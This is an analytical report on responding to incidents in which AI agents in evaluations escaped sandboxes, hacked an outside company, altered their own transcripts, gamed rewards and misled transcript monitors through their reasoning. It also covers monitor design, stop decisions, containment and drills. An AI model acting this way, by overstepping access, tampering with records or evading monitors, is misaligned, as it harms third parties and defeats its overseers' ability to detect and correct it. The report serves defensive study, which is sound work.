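### Dwell time when nobody is looking

Each run in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, but the January incident has a dwell time of six to eight months because dwell time is counted until discovery, even if the intruder stopped long before. Few of Mandiant's cases went undiscovered that long, and in many that did, the intruders were trying to stay hidden. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to conceal anything in these incidents.

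The evidence was in a transcript the whole time, so concealment by the model cannot explain the delay, and more recording would not have shortened it. When nobody is reviewing transcripts, dwell time measures how long it takes before something else prompts the company to look. Anthropic looked because of another company's incident and preparations for an outside investigation. If it had deleted transcripts after 90 days, as many companies do with network logs, it would probably never have found the January case.

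The agent's repeated attempts to stop would have been simple to monitor. An agent that tries eight times to abandon a task is either stuck or in a broken test, and either justifies human review. An alert for repeated attempts to stop doesn't require judging whether the agent is misaligned, and in January it could have gone off during the run.

AISI discovered its own incident much sooner. It had deliberately given its agents internet access, and 10 of the 122 runs involved unauthorised action online. Cyber Daily, a trade news site, reported that AISI opened an investigation within an hour of discovering unusual activity on 28 July. That hour began only when AISI noticed the activity, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's six to eight months. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute has since added real-time monitoring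 of its evaluations and tighter controls on internet access.

### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

Anthropic tested several monitors on the transcripts of its first three incidents. It says the new live monitors catch the behaviour reliably, but it gives no detection or false-alarm rates for them, and it built them after the incidents with this kind of behaviour in mind. The results for its other monitors are more informative.

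| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, share of actions it would have denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, reading the reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Incident flagged |
| Offline monitor, with the reasoning removed | About 50% of actions flagged | Not reported | Would probably have missed the incident |

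Anthropic's offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the event, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the most serious of the three. This is because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the setting was simulated and that no real harm was being done. Without the reasoning, the same monitor flagged about half of the actions.

However, removing the reasoning does not always help. In the internal research model's case, the monitor noticed the problem only because the model recognised the harm and wrote about it. Anthropic suggests this may be because the rest of the transcript did not clearly show that the model had done any harm. A developer that can afford it should run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and look into any transcript that either version flags. This would catch all three incidents but raise more false alarms.

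Anthropic's experiments suggest that a monitor should give limited weight to what a model says it believes. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident itself, the model clearly said so after only about 1% of its actions. In another experiment, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replies acknowledging it from about 11% to 88% at one point in the transcript, but the model was about as likely to continue. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the live internet made it abandon its original route.

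The model's stated belief therefore had little influence on what it did, even if the model was not deliberately lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. Using tools that examine the model's internal state, Anthropic found only weak signs that the model was less certain than it claimed.

Anthropic's staff made the same mistake as the monitor. In July, they said the incidents were closer to operational failures, largely because Claude had repeatedly described the internet as simulated. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own words. A monitor can reasonably treat a written plan to break into an outside system as a warning, but it should be much slower to dismiss a warning because of a written excuse.

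A high detection rate can also be useless in practice. The filters that stop customers from using Claude for hacking flagged more than 40% of the actions in each of the three transcripts. Because the task was a hacking exercise, the instructions triggered the filters before the model had done anything. The filters would stop nearly every run in such tests, so Anthropic switches them off for those tests. The live monitors have to distinguish hacking the assigned target from hacking anything else.

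### How far a transcript can be trusted

A monitor that reads the transcript relies on the transcript being accurate. METR found clear evidence that agents had altered at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it reviewed, or about 7%, so that parts of them did not match what had happened. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because METR's automated search missed some cases. All the alterations it found were small, obvious tests. It found no successful deletions after the fact, but it could not rule out such deletions or larger or subtler alterations.

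OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate these records, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This appears to conflict with METR's finding, since the altered transcripts came from OpenAI. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record, or if OpenAI means that no agent changed a log after the system had stored it. OpenAI does not say whether either is the case, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report when it published its own.

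The two statements also differ in scope. METR reviewed agents that used the main message board, almost entirely between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's review was broader and included training, but its statement covers only the attempts that OpenAI noticed. Neither statement establishes that the records from 19 July are sound. By then agents had administrator control over part of OpenAI's infrastructure, which METR says could have given them new ways to tamper.

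Transcripts can be incomplete for innocent reasons too. Most of the transcripts METR reviewed were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had been reset. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. A developer that treated every gap as tampering would have had to investigate most of its agents.

An accurate transcript can still mislead the model that reviews it. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of its transcript reading and found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocuous description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. A different model might make different mistakes, but it would still be reading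 a one-sided account.

### Adding records that the model does not write

Network equipment, login servers and cloud systems keep their own records, which an agent's reasoning cannot change. These records would have been particularly useful in the Mythos 5 incident, where the model reached the real internet at about action 30 and published its package at about action 1,400. An alarm on the first connection to a public address would have given Anthropic well over a thousand actions to stop the run, without a monitor having to judge whether the model sincerely believed it was in a simulation.

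Comparing the two kinds of record can reveal problems that neither shows alone.

| Transcript | Independent record | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent describes the setting as isolated or simulated | A connection to a public address | Stop the run, whatever the reasoning says |
| No matching action | A login or connection from the agent's machine | Preserve both records and look for a gap, an alteration or another program |
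| An action that should have left a trace | No trace | Check whether logging failed or the entry is false |
| A plan to go beyond the task | Nothing unusual yet | Deny the next risky action and have a person review the plan |

The model's reasoning adds most in the last row, because it can give a warning before there is any movement to detect. For the other rows, the decision to stop the agent should normally be based on the independent record, and the transcript can then help explain what the agent was doing. In one misconfigured test at AISI, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, and this set off a security alert. AISI could detect the attempt from its effect on those systems, without relying on a transcript monitor that might miss it.

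Independent records have gaps too. When OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the package service, their connections would have appeared to outside systems to come from that service. Tracing them to particular agents required other evidence, and the transcripts were a natural source. Network records also miss harmful work that stays within an agent's normal access, such as a deliberate flaw in code it is supposed to write. To detect that, the developer depends on the model's reasoning, code review and tests of what the code does.

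The developer should also send records to a system that agents and their administrator accounts cannot change. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained access to credentials for the company's cloud identity and access service, and a log that such credentials could alter would offer little protection. The developer should keep transcripts and network logs for the same length of time. Otherwise, a search like Anthropic's could find a suspicious transcript after the logs needed to check it had been deleted.

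Anthropic now asks outside testers to monitor a model's reasoning, actions and network activity together, and to tell the monitor exactly what the exercise permits. To match these records, the developer needs a common identifier for each run and an accurate time for each action. The transcripts METR received had only approximate start and end times, so its investigators had to reconstruct when each action happened. They checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

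## Stopping the spread and confirming that it has stopped

Once a login record or a transcript points to a misaligned model, the developer has to decide whether to stop it. If so, the developer has to halt it wherever it is running and remove whatever would let it or another agent regain access. The standard advice for US organisations is in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST. NIST wrote it with human intruders and malicious software in mind, but most of the steps also apply to a model.

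Deciding to stop is the step most likely to fail. Developers can rehearse halting a run, but whoever decides to halt it has incomplete evidence and good reasons to let the work continue. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had traced an alert to the right evaluation but let the evaluation continue.

### The decision to stop

NIST advises organisations to define in advance what counts as an incident and to declare one when events meet the definition. Definitions meant for human intruders may not fit a model. OpenAI found that agents' behaviour did not always fit its traditional safety or security categories. It is now developing triggers that include attempts to bypass a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. With such triggers, staff could have declared an incident in May, when an internal team noticed an agent using the message board.

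Staff who are unsure about an alert tend to wait. In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the results of simulated intrusions at two organisations. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, reports that analysts at one of them reviewed alerts about the testers' activity, could not identify the affected system's owner or function, and marked the activity as a false positive. The analysts had no written procedure for escalating doubtful cases. Similarly, during training at Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings from automated monitors, which kept flawed training environments in use for longer.

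Under OpenAI's rule for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the relevant activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. They no longer need proof of a problem to stop a run. For example, an analyst who could not find out who owned a system would have to pause the activity.

If notifying staff and investigating had taken a full hour on 19 July, an hour and 40 minutes would still have remained before agents read the store of secrets. However, OpenAI describes the rule as part of its monitoring of models' reasoning, and does not say whether it also covers security tools, one of which raised that alert.

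The rule also depends on what staff accept as conclusive. A hurried team might dismiss a network scan because it came from a hacking test. It would be safer to check the scan against the test's written scope and pause if that network was not included. OpenAI also does not define "relevant activity", which could mean one run, every run of an evaluation or every agent that uses the same model.

### Weighing a false stop against delay

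Suppose an alert has a probability *p* of being real, a needless pause costs *C*, and the developer loses *L* if the model reaches its target. Staff can pause at once or investigate for a time *w* first, during which the model has a probability P(*w*) of reaching the target. If the investigation always gives the right answer, an immediate pause is better when

*p* × *L* × P(*w*) > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L* × P(*w*)).

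If a model needs 13 hours on average to gain wide control, as assumed earlier, P(*w*) is 3.8% for a 30-minute investigation. If the loss is $10 million, waiting costs about $377,000 on average when the alert is real. The costs in the table are also invented.

| What staff would pause | Cost of a needless pause | Pause at once if the chance of a real problem exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| One run | $10,000 | 3% |
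| Every run of one evaluation | $100,000 | 21% |
| All work on a family of models | $1 million | 73% |

Staff can therefore pause a single run on weak evidence, then use the 30 minutes to decide whether to stop more runs. A delay as long as the one on 19 July would cost about nine times as much as a 30-minute investigation.

Pausing individual runs also causes little disruption, even when false alarms are common. The detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged one harmless session in 1,000, so pausing every flagged session would interrupt only about 0.1% of the work. Reviewing the paused sessions would probably be a bigger burden than the interruption.

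A late stop can be much more disruptive. OpenAI paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns for the first time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* explains that the pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Not all of this disruption came from the incident, because OpenAI had also concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its own policy required a pause at that level.

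### Who can stop a run, and when it should be automatic

NIST advises giving everybody with a role in incident response the authority they need for it. CISA similarly wants security staff to have "clear authority unhindered by bureaucracy". According to WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, staff at the organisation that missed the simulated intrusion were unsure who had authority to act (*CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope*, 2026). The other organisation, a water utility, had empowered its staff to act fast, and WaterISAC says its better performance was not due to a bigger budget.

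OpenAI is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Stopping a run should require less approval than restarting it. Any on-call responder should be able to pause a run, including at weekends, without asking the team that owns it. Restarting should require approval from someone outside that team, since its members have deadlines and may accept an innocent explanation too readily. No agent should be able to cancel a pause, because in July one agent treated another's message as authorisation to continue an attack.

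People may still respond too slowly. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA issued new defensive guidance in December 2026 as AI-assisted attacks became more common. NIST recommends considering automatic containment, such as halting an infected program or moving a compromised machine to an isolated network, and says staff should also be able to act manually. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation if the people it paged did not respond soon. The company's long-term goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

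Automatic stops are best suited to actions that are never allowed, when the pause is easy to reverse. Examples include a connection to the public internet from a sealed test, the use of a decoy password, and an agent creating an administrator account. A person should normally decide whether to shut down a whole cluster or revoke every credential. If those steps were automatic, a false alarm could stop the company's work, and an agent that learned what triggered them could set them off deliberately.

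If an automatic stop during training deprives the model of reward, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the forbidden behaviour. Anthropic says it modified the monitor it uses in training to avoid creating this incentive, but doesn't explain how.

### Halting every run

Responders usually contain a human intruder by disconnecting the machines and disabling the accounts the intruder controls. With a model, they also have to find every running copy that may be involved. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, continued after its main coordinators had stopped. OpenAI is building tools that can find and halt evaluations by type of work, type of agent or task. On 20 July, it also blocked the evaluation from starting, so that nobody could accidentally launch new agents while responders were stopping the old ones.

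Stopping an agent does not stop the programs it has launched. At Hugging Face, agents installed a program on the company's machines that kept checking for new instructions, so any agent with access to the instruction file could have taken over from another. On 19 July, agents also created public entry points to OpenAI's cloud systems, which potentially exposed part of its internal infrastructure to the internet. Those entry points could have stayed open after every agent had stopped.

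Security teams sometimes let an intruder continue to learn more by watching. NIST warns that this can be dangerous because the intruder may gain further access. An AI developer has less reason to take this risk, since it can halt an agent, save its state and rerun it later in isolation. The rerun may not reproduce the original behaviour if the agent had been exchanging messages with hundreds of others, but halting and rerunning it is usually safer than leaving it connected to a live network.

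Responders need to communicate where the agents cannot read their messages. CISA's testers read the security staff's emails to check whether anyone had noticed them. OpenAI's agents obtained working credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. A developer's own agents may have access to such a platform for ordinary work, so the developer should set up a separate channel for emergencies.

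### Credentials, machines and evidence

Responders should halt the agents before revoking credentials one by one, because an agent could otherwise use a credential that still works to obtain another. They also have to find credentials that would remain valid long after the incident. CISA's testers found cloud credentials with no expiry date at the organisation that missed the simulated intrusion. The access tokens that OpenAI's agents obtained on 9 July were valid for a year, although they did not grant administrator rights.

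Intruders can use some stolen secrets to create new credentials. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents stole the signing key for the package service, which let them create administrator credentials that the service accepted. If responders had deleted one of those credentials, anyone who still had the key could have created another. Responders should therefore replace signing keys first, then the passwords and tokens that the intruder could have read.

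Disabling an account may not be enough either. CISA's testers at the water utility re-enabled a disabled account that still owned an application with access to every employee's mailbox. When responders disable an account, they should also remove its rights and check what it owns.

The utility isolated three compromised computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes, and its staff reinstalled the software before returning the machines to their users. Isolating individual machines is less effective when agents in separate sandboxes use the same service. OpenAI therefore cut its research sandboxes off from the package service and, at first, also blocked outbound network access for all of them. It later removed the package service from that environment entirely.

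NIST recommends considering how long each containment measure should last. An emergency restriction might last a few hours and a temporary restriction might last two weeks, while others become permanent. Setting these limits in advance gives staff a reason to check what has changed before they lift a restriction.

Evidence can disappear during the response. Twenty-six minutes before responders began stopping the evaluation, OpenAI's agents deleted some of the workloads they had created. NIST advises preserving the integrity of incident data and recording where it came from. For a model, the evidence should include the exact weights, the instructions, the transcripts and the state of the sandbox, so that investigators can rerun the agent.

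OpenAI learned how far the incident had spread partly from files it had preserved. Its agents had been storing material in an outside account, and OpenAI copied the files before removing them from public view. The files included the Hugging Face credentials that connected the two incidents. If staff had deleted the files without copying them, they might have taken longer to discover that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company.

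But evidence left in place can help the next intruder. The developer should copy it to storage that no agent can read, then remove the original. The developer should also keep this evidence out of training data, since it may contain working credentials and instructions for breaking in.

### Why eviction is hard

Eviction means removing every account, credential and program through which an intruder could return. OpenAI's clean-up in July took more than a week after the company stopped the evaluation.

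| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and ended six workloads that agents had started |
| 23 July | Reported that all work using the family of research models had stopped, and locked down the weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference (running the trained model) for the main research model and models derived from it |
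| 29 July | Shut down another checkpoint, a saved version from the same family, which had seen little use |

The discovery on 29 July shows that the shutdown reported on 23 July was incomplete. OpenAI does not explain why it stopped training and inference on 25 July if all the work had already ended, though the two statements may cover different models or activities. NIST recommends up-to-date inventories of hardware, software and services. An AI developer also needs an inventory of checkpoints and derived models, including where each one is running, to know whether it has stopped them all.

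Even before this clean-up, agents running on a different model had used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access on 19 July. The stolen signing key and code for creating credentials were in a storage area they could read, so they did not need hidden software or an account that had survived from the earlier intrusion. Withdrawing the original research model would not have prevented this, because any capable agent that found the same files could have tried to use them.

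Human intruders also benefit from incomplete clean-ups, as the dismissed administrator in Keeney's study and the intruder at Capita did. In a test described in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, the agency's team got into an organisation through a tool left over from another company's security test. NIST warns that superficial checks may let an incident continue indefinitely on machines that nobody has examined.

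In most of these cases, the person who returned already knew about the remaining access. But an agent may find such access by chance during an unrelated task, so the developer has to consider every agent that can read the affected storage. The developer can check for leftover credentials by having a fresh agent search for them in an isolated copy of the network. The agent should be closely supervised, and the copy should contain only harmless substitutes for real secrets.

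A company can stop either a human intruder or an agent by cutting off its access, but other copies of the agent's weights may still be inclined to do what that agent did. Deleting the agents' messages in early July had not undone what OpenAI's main research model learned in training. After the second intrusion, OpenAI therefore moved the model's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed other available copies and began changing the keys that protect them. These steps prevent anyone from using the model again by accident, but they do not correct its behaviour.

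### Rebuilding the systems and the model

NIST recommends rebuilding systems or restoring them from clean backups, and checking both the backups and the restored systems for signs of compromise. An organisation may need to replace hardware if a highly sophisticated intruder's methods remain partly unknown. OpenAI began rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage, and reinstalled the software on machines it knew the agents had taken over.

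Developers can also restore an earlier version of a model. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview after noticing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. For example, it had begun writing notes to a "reviewer" even on tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint from before this behaviour began, and changed the training environments to stop the model learning it again.

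Confirming that a checkpoint is clean is harder than scanning a backup for malicious software, because the bad behaviour may be rare and may appear only in unusual circumstances. One partial check is to simulate the incident. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible, then tested it in simulations based partly on the OpenAI and AISI incidents. Another model generated the results of every action, so nothing real was at risk. The trained model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems. The version from before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

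These results suggest that a simulation can reveal a strong inclination to break out. A model that passes may still have a weaker inclination, or may have recognised that the situation was artificial. A developer should therefore combine simulations with restrictions that would contain the model if their results were wrong.

### Deciding when to restart

A warning came before OpenAI resumed hacking tests after its first clean-up. On 6 July, the rebuilt package service rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. The agents still had impossible tasks and still ran on a model inclined to look for other routes, and they soon found one.

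NIST advises fixing the root causes before using restored systems again. For an AI developer, these causes include the model's tasks and training as well as the software flaw. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before they start that every task has a solution, because agents often look for other ways to complete an impossible task.

OpenAI's later restart was more gradual. The company approves each type of work separately, and it kept its largest training run on hold while it studied behaviour in smaller ones. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and restarted most of them after adding live monitoring. It kept some paused until staff could review them individually.

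An absence of new alerts is weak evidence that a clean-up worked, especially if the agents that caused the trouble are not running. Suppose there is a 30% chance that responders missed a way back in, and that normal work would expose it after an average of *m* days. After *t* quiet days of normal work, the chance that they missed something is

0.3 × exp(−*t*/*m*) / (0.3 × exp(−*t*/*m*) + 0.7).

If *m* is 7 days, two quiet weeks reduce the chance from 30% to about 5%. If *m* is 60 days, they reduce it only to 25%. The developer can learn more quickly by having an agent search for remaining access than by waiting for one to find it.

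### Testing readiness

CISA's published tests show how differently organisations respond to similar intrusions. In a 2022 test described by CISA (2023), an organisation with mature defences did not detect the testers at all, even when they tried to trigger a response. The results of five tests are:

| Organisation tested | Detection and response | Reported reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure organisation, 2022 | Never noticed the testers | Too little monitoring of machines and network traffic |
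| Federal agency, published July 2024 | Had not noticed after five months, when CISA told staff | Poor collection and analysis of logs, bureaucracy, decentralised teams |
| Critical infrastructure organisation, published November 2024 | Found early signs but did not act promptly | Too few technical controls, insufficient staff training |
| Government services organisation, published August 2026 | Never noticed the testers | Thousands of false alarms, disconnected teams, unclear authority |
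| Water utility, published August 2026 | Isolated three computers within 2 to 20 minutes | Staff knew what normal activity looked like and could act quickly |

SecurityWeek reports that the testers at the federal agency also compromised a partner organisation and used it to reach a second partner. ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* attributes part of the failure to poor log keeping, so faster decisions alone might not have helped. At the water utility, the quick response stopped the testers' first attempts. CISA then continued the test assuming an intruder had got in, and the testers eventually gained full control of the network. Defenders therefore still need to restrict what an account can reach, even if they can isolate it quickly.

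These are a handful of organisations, most of which volunteered, so their results do not show how often a typical company would fail. The testers were also human, but unclear authority and mistaken dismissals would affect the response to an AI agent in much the same way.

AI developers should also rehearse working with outside investigators. According to AllMind AI's *CISA Shares Lessons Learned from an Incident Response Engagement*, intruders in a real breach of a federal agency went undetected for three weeks, and an untested response plan made it harder for outsiders to help. A drill should include giving an outside investigator access to transcripts and network logs.

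The drill should use an agent with a genuine account and take place without warning, sometimes at a weekend. The developer should measure:

- the time from the agent's first unauthorised action to the first alert
- the time from that alert until someone with authority to stop the agent sees it
- the time that person takes to decide
- the time from the decision until every agent and every program it started has stopped
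- the number of credentials, accounts and model copies that still work after the clean-up
- how often staff stop harmless activity or dismiss a real problem

Measuring how thorough a clean-up is requires planting harmless accounts and credentials for responders to find. If they find eight of ten, they have probably missed about a fifth of the real ones too. At that rate, finding 22 real accounts would suggest a total of 27 or 28. The estimate is rough because real accounts may be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

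A few successful drills are not enough to show that the response is reliable. If staff stop the agent in time in all of ten independent drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, using a 95% confidence bound. The drills should also vary, because staff who respond well to a scenario they have practised may still hesitate when an agent does something unfamiliar.
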